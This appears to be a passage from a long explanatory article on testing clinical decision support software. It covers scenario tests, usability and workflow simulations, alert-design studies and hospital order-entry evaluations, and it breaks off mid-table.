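# Scenario-based testing and workflow simulation of clinical decision support under human oversight

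## What is tested, and how a governance claim becomes a scenario

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores, drafts or recommendations about a particular patient. Hospitals often approve it on the understanding that a person stays in charge of what happens next. Scenario-based testing checks whether this is true before patients depend on it. A scenario is a prepared case with fixed inputs, a sequence of events and an expected behaviour, which testers write down in advance. They then run the case and compare what happens with what they expected. A workflow simulation also imitates the clinical work around the tool, either with people in a mock ward or with a computer model.

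### From drug alerts to drafted plans

Most clinicians encounter CDS as a warning. For example, when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a message appears before the order goes through. Warnings about allergies, drug interactions and doses are among the most common, according to *Clinical decision support (CDS) alerts*, a glossary page from the US government's eCQI Resource Center. PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a federally funded US patient-safety primer, lists other types of CDS, including default doses, help in choosing an antibiotic from laboratory findings, and scores that identify hospital patients likely to deteriorate. By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals had electronic records with some form of CDS.

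An interruptive alert is a warning that halts the clinician's task until they respond. It is a hard stop if the clinician cannot dismiss it without changing the order or getting permission. An override is a decision to go ahead against the tool's advice or warning. Overrides are often sensible, but PSNet cautions that excessive or poorly targeted warnings lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to them.

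Language models have widened the range of clinical decision support. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, which Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, built into its electronic record. The model automatically reviews every visit at each major decision point and returns a response in one of three traffic-light colours. Penda chose a fast model over one that reasons at greater length because clinicians cannot act on feedback that arrives too late.

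At the most automated end of the range, the software drafts the whole plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system called g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with patient actors. The system interviews the patient by text while a separate component checks each of its replies and removes any individual medical advice. The system then writes a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

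### What "human in the loop" commits people to

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve the tool's output before it takes effect. Medicine borrowed the idea from engineering, and BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend it.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for health computing with no connection to g-AMIE, defines human oversight in its *Proposed Policy Positions* as the process by which a qualified person, or a defined group, oversees AI systems. The document divides "human in the loop" into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to build and refine the tool. The clinical loop covers who prompts the tool at the point of care, who reads the output, and whether clinicians accept, modify or override it. The governance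 loop covers what an organisation deploys, who approves it and on what evidence. The learning loop covers monitoring and updates after launch. A companion chart, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves before anything happens, from a human "on the loop", who supervises software that acts by itself and steps in if needed. AMIA's *Policy Summit Pre-Reads* present both documents as drafts for discussion at a 2026 meeting in Washington.

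The definition of oversight specifies who oversees but not what that person must be able to do, so no observation could show that oversight had failed. AMIA itself warns that having a clinician check the output is not enough. Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, gives four conditions for an effective check: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. Testers can vary most of these conditions. For example, they can give a pharmacist two minutes instead of ten, or hide a laboratory result, and count the errors that reach the patient.

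Should the presence of a reviewer lower a tool's risk rating before anyone has tested the reviewer? AMIA observes that people generally see clinician-mediated CDS as lower risk. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a validation framework for AI agents in drug development, take a stricter line. They treat human review as a control that needs validating like any other, and they score the risk first:

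R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact)

The autonomy score, A, runs from 1 to 10. Purely advisory software scores 5, and direct patient care carries a multiplier of 3. If the other two multipliers take their lowest value of 1, a tool that only recommends doses scores 15, which the framework rates "high". The rating then rises to "very high", the minimum for anything in direct patient care. The multipliers are illustrative, and the framework is designed for clinical trials, but the order of its steps also applies to bedside care. Advisory software starts with a lower score than software that acts, and review can reduce the rating further only later, when assessors consider the risk that remains with controls in place.

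Some critics doubt that human review achieves much. In a *Lancet* viewpoint quoted by the health forum HIFA (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure and automation bias make oversight symbolic. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, and experiments have measured it in clinicians. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a software engineering guide, cites Green's 2022 comparison of 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the functions those policies gave them. This finding is a good reason for suspicion, but it cannot settle whether a particular hospital's signature step works. The guide considers that question open until the team that deploys the step tests it.

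A governance claim is a checkable statement about how the tool and its overseers will behave. "No order is sent without a signature" qualifies because one unsigned order would refute it, whereas almost any event is compatible with "A clinician oversees the tool." Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the association, in its non-binding framework of October 2026, similarly asks healthcare providers to define what an AI system may do and what oversight its safe use requires.

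### Accuracy, behaviour and outcome

People evaluating CDS ask whether its advice is accurate, whether the behaviour of the tool and its overseers matches the governance claims, and whether patients fare better. Scenario tests and workflow simulations mainly address the second question, which evidence of accurate advice or better patient outcomes does not answer.

AI Consult shows that a tool's alerts can be judged sound without measurably improving patient outcomes. The trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without the language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The medical reference service epocrates reports that expert reviewers judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of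 patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* likewise describes better decisions with no significant change in short-term outcomes. These results don't measure how the system behaved, such as whether a red alert appeared every time the rules called for one, or whether a clinician could close the visit without reading it.

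Conversely, a signature step can work perfectly, holding every message until a physician approves it, even when a message omits important information. For example, one note that g-AMIE drafted failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care.

Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, base their evaluation method only on a system's behaviour. Their design for an antibiotic adviser can either recommend a class of antibiotic or abstain, which means explicitly refusing to recommend. Abstention counts as correct when the written rules require it. They use invented cases that each isolate one mechanism and are not meant to represent a real patient population. They call passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for clinical use, which seems right because a tool can follow bad rules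 faithfully.

Researchers have paid too little attention to behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured short-term task performance. Accountability and patient safety were often discussed but rarely tested.

### Who interrupts whom

"Interruption" has two meanings in this field, and the tests for them have little in common.

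Penda reserves AI Consult's red alerts, which interrupt the visit, for cases where harm is especially likely or severe. It reasons that such alerts will usually be right and so justify the interruption. A tester wants to know whether the alert appears in dangerous cases, does not appear in harmless ones, and gets read. The number of alerts per shift also matters, because too many can cause alert fatigue.

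In the other sense, a stop is a person's act of halting the tool or blocking its recommendation. The EU's AI Act expects controls of this kind, and *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies them to software that reads prostate scans. Uncertain scans go to manual review, and a user who distrusts a result can override it, send the case to a radiologist and record why. The tester checks who can stop the tool, how quickly the stop takes effect, and what happens to anything already under way. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* holds that clinicians should be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision. That takes more than closing the software, because a dose the tool recommended an hour ago may already be in a syringe.

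The vocabulary is a trap: a hard stop halts the clinician, while a stop halts the tool.

### Four claims about an antibiotic dosing tool

The example here is an invented tool that recommends doses of an antibiotic which the kidneys clear from the blood. When the kidneys fail, the drug builds up and can do harm, so the tool needs a recent blood test of kidney function. A hospital has approved the tool on the basis of four claims. The hospital's 2,000 mg dose limit in the second claim is a review threshold, the score or condition at which a case must go to a person. Passing the case to a pharmacist is escalation, which means handing it to someone more senior or more specialised. The signature step is an authorisation gate, a point in the software that no action can pass without approval from a person entitled to give it.

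| Governance claim | Scenario that should trigger the safeguard | Scenario that should not |
|---|---|---|
| The tool abstains when the kidney test is over 24 hours old | Blood drawn 25 hours before the request. Expected: no dose, with "kidney test out of date" as the reason | Blood drawn 23 hours before the request. Expected: a dose |
| Doses above the limit go to a pharmacist | The tool calculates 2,250 mg. Expected: the case enters the pharmacist's queue and the order waits | The tool calculates 1,750 mg. Expected: the case goes straight to the prescriber |
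| No order leaves without an entitled signature | A student with no right to prescribe signs. Expected: the order stays put and the log records a refusal | A doctor with prescribing rights signs. Expected: the order reaches the pharmacy once |
| A stop takes effect before the next dose | A doctor stops the tool at 13:40, with a dose due at 14:00. Expected: the chart shows the dose as held | A doctor stops the tool for the patient in the next bed. Expected: this patient's 14:00 dose stays due |

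The right-hand column guards against tools that pass without being useful. For example, a tool that never recommended anything would pass the 25-hour scenario but fail the 23-hour one.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes how to turn a table row into a test. The tester names the oversight function, builds a sequence of events that could prove the claim false, and decides beforehand what observation would establish control. The author's own approval queue failed an audit of this kind. For a clinical tool, this method has seven items, and the stop claim needs all of them.

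The trigger is a doctor pressing the tool's stop button at 13:40. The inputs are a patient already on the tool's dosing schedule, with a recent kidney test and a dose below the limit, so that no other safeguard can explain the result. The actors are the doctor and the nurse who gives the drug. The expected behaviour is that the chart shows the 14:00 dose as held and the prescriber gets a request to decide on treatment manually, because a patient with a serious infection is no safer if the antibiotic stops without the prescriber knowing. The time limit is 14:00. For log evidence, testers collect the times of the stop and the chart change, and the nurse's record of what the patient received. The pass rule is that in every run, the patient receives no further dose from the tool's schedule unless a prescriber places a new order for it.

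Writing the items down tends to expose gaps in the claim. "Over 24 hours old", for example, doesn't specify when the 24 hours start. If a nurse draws blood at 07:00, the laboratory reports at 09:00, and a doctor asks for a dose at 08:00 the next morning, the test is 25 hours old counted from the blood draw and 23 counted from the report. The table uses the time of the blood draw, and somebody at the hospital has to confirm that choice before the scenario has a right answer. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, use the term "unclaimed decision" for a consequential choice, such as a threshold, that nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying in public. A scenario can show that the tool obeys a threshold such as the 24-hour limit, but not that the threshold is right.

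The main scoring measure Gárate and colleagues propose is concordance, the share of cases in which the output matches the expected behaviour. If the dosing tool matches in seven of the eight scenarios above, its concordance is 87.5%. That might be tolerable if the failure were a needless referral to the pharmacist, but it would be alarming if the failure were an order released on a student's signature. The pass rule therefore has to state which claims allow no failures.

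Their adviser follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same inputs, so one run per case is enough. A language model may answer differently each time. If it completes 20 runs of one scenario without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on its true failure rate is still nearly 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

### Which part each kind of simulation exercises

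The pharmacist claim depends on software, on a person and on the staffing of a whole service, and no single method covers all three.

A software test suite submits the 2,250 mg case and checks that it reaches the queue. This test is quick to repeat, and it should be run on a copy of the system because a failed test of a live gate can send a real order. Test orders for fictitious patients in a hospital's own installed system also catch problems in local settings, such as a queue with no pharmacist assigned.

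Neither method tests the pharmacist. To do that, researchers put clinicians in a simulated ward or pharmacy, plant an error such as a wrong body weight, and see whether the clinicians find it with the time and information they would have in practice. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that a reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may be unable to detect a fault several steps earlier, so the simulation tests the screen as well as the person reading it.

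Computer models of workflow test whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of work. If twelve high doses arrive every hour and each takes six minutes to review, one pharmacist falls twelve minutes further behind every hour, however good their judgement. Simulated patients and hospitals, which may be actors, programs or both, connect the parts, so that a delay in the queue can change what happens to the patient.

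Silent running is a stage between simulation and use in which the hospital runs the tool on live data without showing its output to the clinicians treating the patients. NYU Langone Health monitors new tools this way for months before sending live alerts to a small group of physicians, its informatics chief says in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*. For the dosing tool, a silent month would show how often doses for real patients exceed the 2,000 mg limit, but not whether the pharmacist catches a wrong dose, because no pharmacist would see the tool's output.

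## Clinicians observed in simulated work, from the early 2000s

Researchers have to watch clinicians use a tool to learn what they do with its output. A detailed early account of how to do this without involving patients comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. In 2000 it introduced bar-code software for giving medicines. A nurse scans the patient's wristband, sees a list of the medicines due, and scans each package. If the drug, dose, route or time doesn't match the doctor's order, a warning appears.

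*Usability Testing and the Relation of Clinical Information Systems to Patient Safety* (2005) describes how researchers tested this software, and a hand-held version of it, on nurses doing a simulated medication round. One problem they found was that when an order expired, the software removed the medicine from the nurse's list, even if the patient had not received it. This was what the designers intended, so a programmer checking the software against its specification would have passed it. Nurses noticed that medicines were missing and became confused. Most eventually worked out that the patient should have had the medicine and gave it, but they said the design created a new way to miss a dose.

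On the hand-held device, the on-screen keyboard covered part of the patient's allergy list. Each worked on its own, so only someone trying to use both would notice the problem. The researchers identified six side effects of this kind across the two systems. The developers then changed the software so that the keyboard no longer covers the allergies and a nurse gets a notice before an expiring order disappears.

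### From ward observation to a finished test

Three observers first spent 79 hours on wards in three hospitals, watching nurses use the bar-code software. None of these hospitals used the hand-held device, so a researcher interviewed nurses elsewhere who had tried it briefly. The team then chose the most troublesome parts of the work and wrote "probes", moments in a case that force the participant to deal with one of those difficulties. Staff stories about a new system are another good source of probes.

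A case needs enough detail for a clinician to treat it as a real patient, including laboratory values, progress notes and earlier prescriptions. The bar-code test recreated a busy 9 a.m. round with four to six patients. The nurse listened to a taped handover, chose the order in which to see the patients, and scanned empty packages and simulated wristbands. The testers staged interruptions during the round, in which a manager asked the nurse to work an extra shift, a patient's wife asked for water for him, and the laboratory phoned with two critical results. The nurse had to decide which of these could wait.

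Some teams instead base their scenarios on the software being tested. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* describes tests of three interruptive alerts for children's respiratory infections. One appears when a clinician orders an antibiotic for a streptococcal throat infection without a positive test. The team based its scenarios on the alerts, with advice from paediatric clinicians, and the physicians who had built the alerts piloted the scenarios. Such scenarios can show whether a clinician understands an alert and knows how to resolve it, but they are less likely to expose hazards that the builders did not anticipate.

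Lyell, Lustig and colleagues say in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support* that clinical experts should help design both the cases and the reference answers, then validate them. In their chest X-ray experiment, a radiologist checked every case and its diagnosis. Without this step, testers can't tell whether a clinician who disagrees with the reference answer is wrong or has found an error in it.

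A pilot run comes next, usually at least a day before the real sessions. In theirs, the Veterans researchers found that a software patch installed shortly before the hand-held test made intravenous orders disappear from the screen, and they had to reschedule.

Two testers ran each session, which lasted 90 to 120 minutes. One supplied the interruptions while the other took notes and reminded the nurse to think aloud, or say what they were thinking as they worked. Each session was also filmed. Thinking aloud helps explain mistakes, but it is an extra task, so it can distort measurements of speed. Afterwards the testers interviewed the nurse about anything confusing and handed out a satisfaction questionnaire. Analysts then ranked the problems by the risk to patients and by how easily the developers could fix them.

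Only five nurses tested each version. The researchers cite a rule of thumb that three to five users find about 85% of major usability problems. If each user has an independent probability p of running into a problem, n users find it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each user has a 0.32 probability (p) of encountering a problem, a test with five users has an 85% chance of revealing it. For a problem that affects only one user in twenty, the chance with five nurses falls to 23%. Five users are therefore enough to find most obstacles that affect many people, but they can easily miss rare and dangerous ones, which need a scenario written to test for them.

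### How much of the ward to build

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real work. Lyell and colleagues argue that a simulation needs to capture only the essentials of a decision, as long as participants have the information and tools they would expect in practice. For someone reading an X-ray, these include the patient's complaint and a viewer with zoom and contrast controls.

In their experiment, 34 medical students each diagnosed nine cases online, three with correct advice, three with incorrect advice and three with none. The researchers wrote the advice but presented it as coming from an AI system, a technique known as "Wizard of Oz". Accuracy was 60% without advice, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice. Screen-only tests like this one are cheap, easy to repeat and give researchers close control over what each participant sees, but they leave out phone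 calls and questions from the patient.

A mock clinic adds a consulting room and an actor who plays the patient. At the University of Melbourne's simulation laboratory, general practitioners (GPs) sit at a workstation with a working record system and call the actor in from a waiting room, while researchers watch through a one-way mirror. The laboratory's staff say in Open Forum's *Testing the virtual clinic* (2026) that faults found at this stage are simple and inexpensive to fix. However, samples are small because each consultation needs an actor, a room and a paid doctor. *Implementing a QCancer risk tool into general practice consultations*, an earlier Australian study with 15 GPs, cites evidence that doctors' behaviour with simulated patients predicts their performance in practice.

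Running a simulation on a real ward adds the actual staffing, noise, wireless network and walk to the medicine cupboard. But it takes up staff and space that patients may need. A test order could also end up in a real patient's record, so the Veterans researchers insist on a clearly identified test account filled with realistic data.

How realistic a simulation needs to be depends on the claim being tested. With the antibiotic dosing tool described earlier, testers need only a screen to find out whether a prescriber understands "kidney test out of date". To find out whether a stop issued at 13:40 reaches the nurse before the 14:00 dose, they need a nurse, a drug chart and some distance between the nurse and the doctor.

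### Measuring what an alert does

*Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors* describes the four grades of warning in one English teaching hospital's prescribing system. The most serious are hard stops, followed by warnings that require the doctor's password, warnings that require a tick in a box, and messages that only supply information.

A hospital's logs can show how a doctor responded to a warning, but not whether the doctor read it, what the doctor took it to mean, or whether overriding it was right. Simulation can help answer each of these questions.

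*Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout* compared two screen designs. One placed each alert beside the information that triggered it, and the other collected the alerts in a single table. Each physician tried both designs, using a set of eight scenarios, while an eye tracker measured how long they looked at the alerts and how often they switched between the alerts and the prescription. The researchers wanted to know whether the table would interrupt prescribing less without reducing physicians' attention to the alerts. They needed both measures because a design that physicians ignored would also interrupt them very little.

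In *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency* (2014), Russ, Zillich and colleagues had 20 Veterans Affairs prescribers work through scenarios with both the original drug alerts and a redesigned set. With the redesigned alerts, prescribers resolved alerts faster and made fewer prescribing errors. Healthcare Innovation's *Electronic Medication Alerts Designed to Reduce Prescribing Errors* reports that prescribers in the same experiment sometimes cancelled a drug when they thought they were ordering it, or the reverse. An accidental cancellation could look like a heeded warning in a hospital's statistics. Testers can detect it by asking prescribers what they meant to do and comparing the answer with the order left in the system.

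Showing an alert again during the same ordering session did not substantially reduce errors, according to Indiana University School of Medicine (2014). This suggests that failing to notice the alert was not the main problem. Russ also thought there were still too many errors even with the new design.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert in real use that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it more than half the time. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, all of which can be good practice, so an override is not necessarily a failure. When clinicians accepted the alert's pre-selected order, they signed it only about a third of the time, so accepting an alert does not mean that the patient gets the treatment.

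A scenario has a reference answer, so testers can separate good overrides from bad ones. They should include both justified and unjustified alerts and report the results for each separately. For example, clinicians who override eight of ten unjustified alerts and one of ten justified alerts are performing fairly well, but the combined override rate of 45% does not show this.

*Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective* (Scott, Shah and colleagues, 2011) compared interruptive (modal) alerts with non-modal ones in a scenario experiment with junior doctors, because large numbers of unimportant modal alerts persistently interrupt prescribing. A doctor may respond correctly to a warning about one drug and then forget to order the next, so a tester can note what the doctor was doing when the alert appeared, how long the doctor took to resume, and whether any step was missed. The Veterans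 analysts searched their videos for tasks that nurses had postponed or dropped.

### The near-hard-stop trial

A randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals shows the risk of judging an alert by the clinician's immediate response. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) summarises the trial, which Strom's team had published the previous year. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians still went ahead.

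The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to either this existing practice or an alert that blocked the order. The alert was only "nearly" a hard stop because clinicians could get around it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating on the screen that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immunity. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts.

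The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the intervention group, and on 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) when an alert would have appeared in the control group. The reordering rate was therefore about half as high with the alert (42.8%) as without it (86.5%). Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the alert as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is a reduction in odds, based on an odds ratio of 0.12. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

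The hospitals' ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether a trial with a control group was ethical. It later stopped the trial early because of treatment delays in the alert group. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Penn Medicine says that none of the four were harmed as a result. It is unknown whether the alert prevented enough bleeding to justify the delays, because nobody had reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

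Most published results on alerts are more favourable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. It singles out two exceptions, the Philadelphia trial and a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. Both alerts pushed clinicians to reduce treatment that some patients needed.

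A simulation that used the same ten-minute measure would have counted the alert as a success. To reveal the delays beforehand, the scenarios would have needed a patient for whom the usual advice was wrong, such as someone taking the antibiotic for a severe infection who also needs warfarin because of a mechanical heart valve. This case is especially revealing because the alert instructed anyone ordering warfarin for a patient on the antibiotic to discontinue the antibiotic. It mentioned phoning the pharmacy only for clinicians who urgently needed to prescribe the antibiotic.

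The scenario would also have had to continue long after the alert closed. Testers can compress the time by moving from the blocked order to the evening shift and then the next morning, with a new doctor at each handover. The cast should include a pharmacist who, in one version, doesn't answer the phone. The expected behaviour would be that the patient receives the necessary drug by a stated hour, or that a doctor records a decision to use something else.

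Choosing such a patient deliberately is important. Alerts in the intervention group involved 52 patients, four of whom had delays. If testers had drawn five of the 52 at random for their scenarios, they would have missed all four about two-thirds of the time.

### Fictitious patients, with and without the tool

Some researchers use simulated cases to estimate a tool's effect, much as a clinical trial estimates the effect of a drug. Sintchenko, Coiera and colleagues (2004), in *Comparative Impact of Guidelines, Clinical Data, and Decision Support on Prescribing Decisions*, compared clinicians' antibiotic prescribing on eight simulated web-based cases under four conditions: no support, guidelines, laboratory reports, and laboratory reports plus a decision support system. *A randomized simulation trial evaluating ABiMed, a clinical decision support system* (2024) used the same approach for medication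 reviews, in which a pharmacist interviews a patient and looks for ways to improve their drug treatment. Thirty-nine pharmacists each reviewed four fictitious patients, two without the tool and two with it.

In a crossover design, each clinician works under both conditions. Comparing clinicians with themselves largely cancels out differences in skill, so the design needs fewer participants. If clinicians' scores with and without the tool have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover with 10 clinicians measures the tool's effect as precisely as a trial that splits 40 clinicians into two groups.

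But a crossover brings its own biases. The patients reviewed with the tool may happen to be easier, or clinicians may improve with practice and tire towards the end. Researchers can balance these effects by varying which patients come with the tool and which come first. With four fictitious patients, this takes four groups:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients A and B, with the tool | Patients C and D, without it |
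| 2 | Patients A and B, without the tool | Patients C and D, with it |
| 3 | Patients C and D, with the tool | Patients A and B, without it |
| 4 | Patients C and D, without the tool | Patients A and B, with it |

Under this arrangement, clinicians in groups 1 and 3 may still remember the tool's advice and apply it in the second session, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Having everyone start without the tool avoids this problem, but then researchers can't separate the tool's effect from improvement through practice.

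Lamy, Falcoff and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Trials for Evaluating Clinical Decision Support Systems*, offer a model protocol intended to maximise statistical power and avoid several common biases. They consider these trials simpler than clinical trials but not a complete replacement for them. They also provide code for analysing the results with linear mixed models. A simple version for the design above would be:

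score = baseline + tool effect + session effect + clinician effect + patient effect + random error

The clinician term accounts for some people being better at the task than others, and the patient term accounts for some cases being harder. Without these terms, the analysis would treat the 156 reviews by 39 pharmacists as independent, and the result would seem more certain than it is.

The choice of score can also favour the tool. *Impact on clinical guideline adherence of Orient-COVID* (Jammal, Saab and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised simulation trial of a tool that guides COVID-19 care through decision trees. As the title indicates, the trial was about adherence to guidelines. When a tool encodes the same guideline that supplies the reference answers, a higher score shows that clinicians followed the tool, not that the guideline suits the patient.

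Heavy use of a tool does not show that it improves decisions. In *OrderRex clinical user testing*, Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020) gave 43 physicians five simulated cases and randomly allocated which cases came with a system that suggests tests and treatments. Physicians used its suggestions in 98% of the cases where they could, and about 95% thought it would be useful in their work. They placed slightly more orders with the system than without it (a median of 16 against 15), but the orders were comparable in clinical appropriateness.

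### An anaesthetic crisis and a cancer prompt

Two groups of researchers have recently focused more on how a tool changes the way people work. For *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (2025), Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues staged an emergency in a full-scale operating theatre at a German teaching hospital. Fourteen teams, each with an anaesthesiologist and a nurse, looked after a computer-controlled manikin during an appendix operation, while two people played the surgeons. Two minutes in, the patient began to develop malignant hyperthermia, a rare and life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs. The scenario ended when the team ordered the antidote.

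Half of the teams had Cassandra, a prototype that displays a suspected diagnosis, its symptoms and six alternatives. A researcher in the control room secretly operated it, updating the symptoms to match the manikin. Even at this level of fidelity, the simulation did not reproduce the patient's temperature or skin colour, so an instructor gave them over a loudspeaker when teams asked.

The researchers expected Cassandra to speed up diagnosis. Teams with it took 545 seconds on average, and teams without it took 519. With only seven teams in each group, this result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the means and standard deviations, runs from about four minutes faster with the tool to five minutes slower. Nurses reported a lower workload with the tool, with a score of 7.71 on a standard scale compared with 10.74 without it. The difference for anaesthesiologists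 was not statistically significant.

The videos were more informative. All the teams with Cassandra ordered a blood gas test, which makes the diagnosis more reliable, while many of the others settled on a diagnosis without one. Nurses on the Cassandra teams also contributed more to the discussion. But most of these teams consulted Cassandra when they might otherwise have phoned a senior physician, and phoned the physician later.

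This finding matters to hospitals that rely on escalation to a senior colleague, but it is less clear that the delay removed a useful check. In five of the six teams without Cassandra that the researchers describe, the phone call did not influence the decision, because the anaesthesiologist had already reached a diagnosis and was reporting it. The scenario also had only one correct answer, which the tool supported. Testing whether a later call matters when the tool is wrong would require a different scenario.

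*Evaluating a Clinical Decision Support Tool for Cancer Risk Assessment* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Chima and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in a Melbourne mock clinic of a prompt that appears in the patient's record when someone has lost weight unintentionally, which can be a sign of cancer. Ten GPs each saw one high-risk and one low-risk patient, both played by actors. The GPs did not know beforehand that the study was about cancer. The researchers filmed the consultations, recorded the GPs' screens and cursor movements, and then interviewed the doctors and actors.

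The GPs found the prompt unobtrusive and mostly acted in line with it, though not automatically. None ordered the blood test for ovarian cancer that it recommended, and four rejected a stool test in favour of more direct investigations such as colonoscopy. Half mentioned the prompt to the patient. Most did not open the explanations behind its recommendations, which suggests that many clinicians would not check the tool's reasoning even where a hospital could truthfully claim that they are able to.

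Half of the GPs either felt compelled to follow the prompt or, when asked, raised ethical or legal concerns about ignoring it. One said it "makes me feel like it's a must", although the GPs generally thought its wording left the decision to them and they could override it in the software without any effort.

All ten were using the prompt for the first time. *Using clinical simulation to evaluate a video telehealth consultation summary application* points out that some difficulties seen in a single session may disappear with practice. Compliance may also decline, as it did after three months in Philadelphia. A single session can't show either change.

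The same laboratory then tested a prompt for pancreatic cancer, triggered by unintended weight loss or newly diagnosed diabetes. Martinez-Gutierrez, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Tool for Early Pancreatic Cancer Detection in Primary Care*, explain that only about 1% of primary care patients have unintended weight loss, so a clinical trial would take a lot of time and money. Of the 72 GPs they invited by email, 12 responded and 11 took part. These volunteers may be more interested in such tools than their colleagues are, but they still had reservations. One said that following the prompt literally would mean ordering scans for "a huge number of people". Half worried that junior doctors would follow it without considering the patient's whole history, because ignoring it could expose them to legal action.

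## Test patients and test orders in hospital systems, from 2009

A simulation can show how clinicians respond to an alert, but the alert first has to appear on the ward. Most US hospitals buy the rules behind their prescribing warnings from an outside company and choose which warnings to switch on, so doctors at two hospitals with the same software may see different warnings. The largest scenario test of CDS checks what each hospital's own system does. The Leapfrog Group, a coalition of US healthcare purchasers, runs the test as part of a voluntary annual survey and publishes the results.

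The test is the CPOE Evaluation Tool. CPOE stands for computerised physician order entry, the software doctors use to order drugs. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the University of Utah designed the tool. Hospitals could first take the test in May 2008, with graded results to follow in 2009, according to PSQH's *The Leapfrog Group's CPOE Standard and Evaluation Tool*. Almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024.

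### How a hospital takes the test

Staff download a list of 10 to 14 fictitious patients (9 to 13 in the 2025 edition) and admit them as if they were real, with ages, weights, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results. They have three hours for this, then another three to enter a set of drug orders and report what happened. The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) require them to use either the live system or an exact copy.

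A licensed prescriber who regularly orders drugs at the hospital has to enter the test orders. Pharmacists and IT staff may not. The prescriber signs each order, because some warnings appear only at signing, then writes down any warnings and cancels the order before starting the next. If the hospital shows some staff fewer warnings, the test has to use the setting that shows the fewest. Teams testing in the live system also need to tell other departments about the test orders, so that nobody dispenses the drugs or bills for them.

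Pop-up warnings count, and so do less intrusive signals such as a coloured flag beside the order. Information the prescriber has to click to see does not count, nor does a message that goes only to a pharmacist. For excessive doses and wrong routes, a hospital also gets credit if its system blocks the order. In the practice test, the prescriber orders 1,000 mg a day of the epilepsy drug phenytoin, and the system passes if it warns about the dose or makes it impossible to enter.

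In *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) explain that experts based almost all of the scenarios on real incidents in which preventable errors injured or killed patients. The scenarios therefore cover known dangers but are not a representative sample of prescribers' mistakes.

The current version has eight categories of order. The table gives an example of each and the average scores at 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018, taken from *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023). Those hospitals took a version that split two of the categories in half and also tested allergy warnings, on which they averaged 98%.

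| Category | Example of a test order | Average score, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate combination | Two similar sedatives, clonazepam and lorazepam | 78% for interactions, 70% for duplicated treatment |
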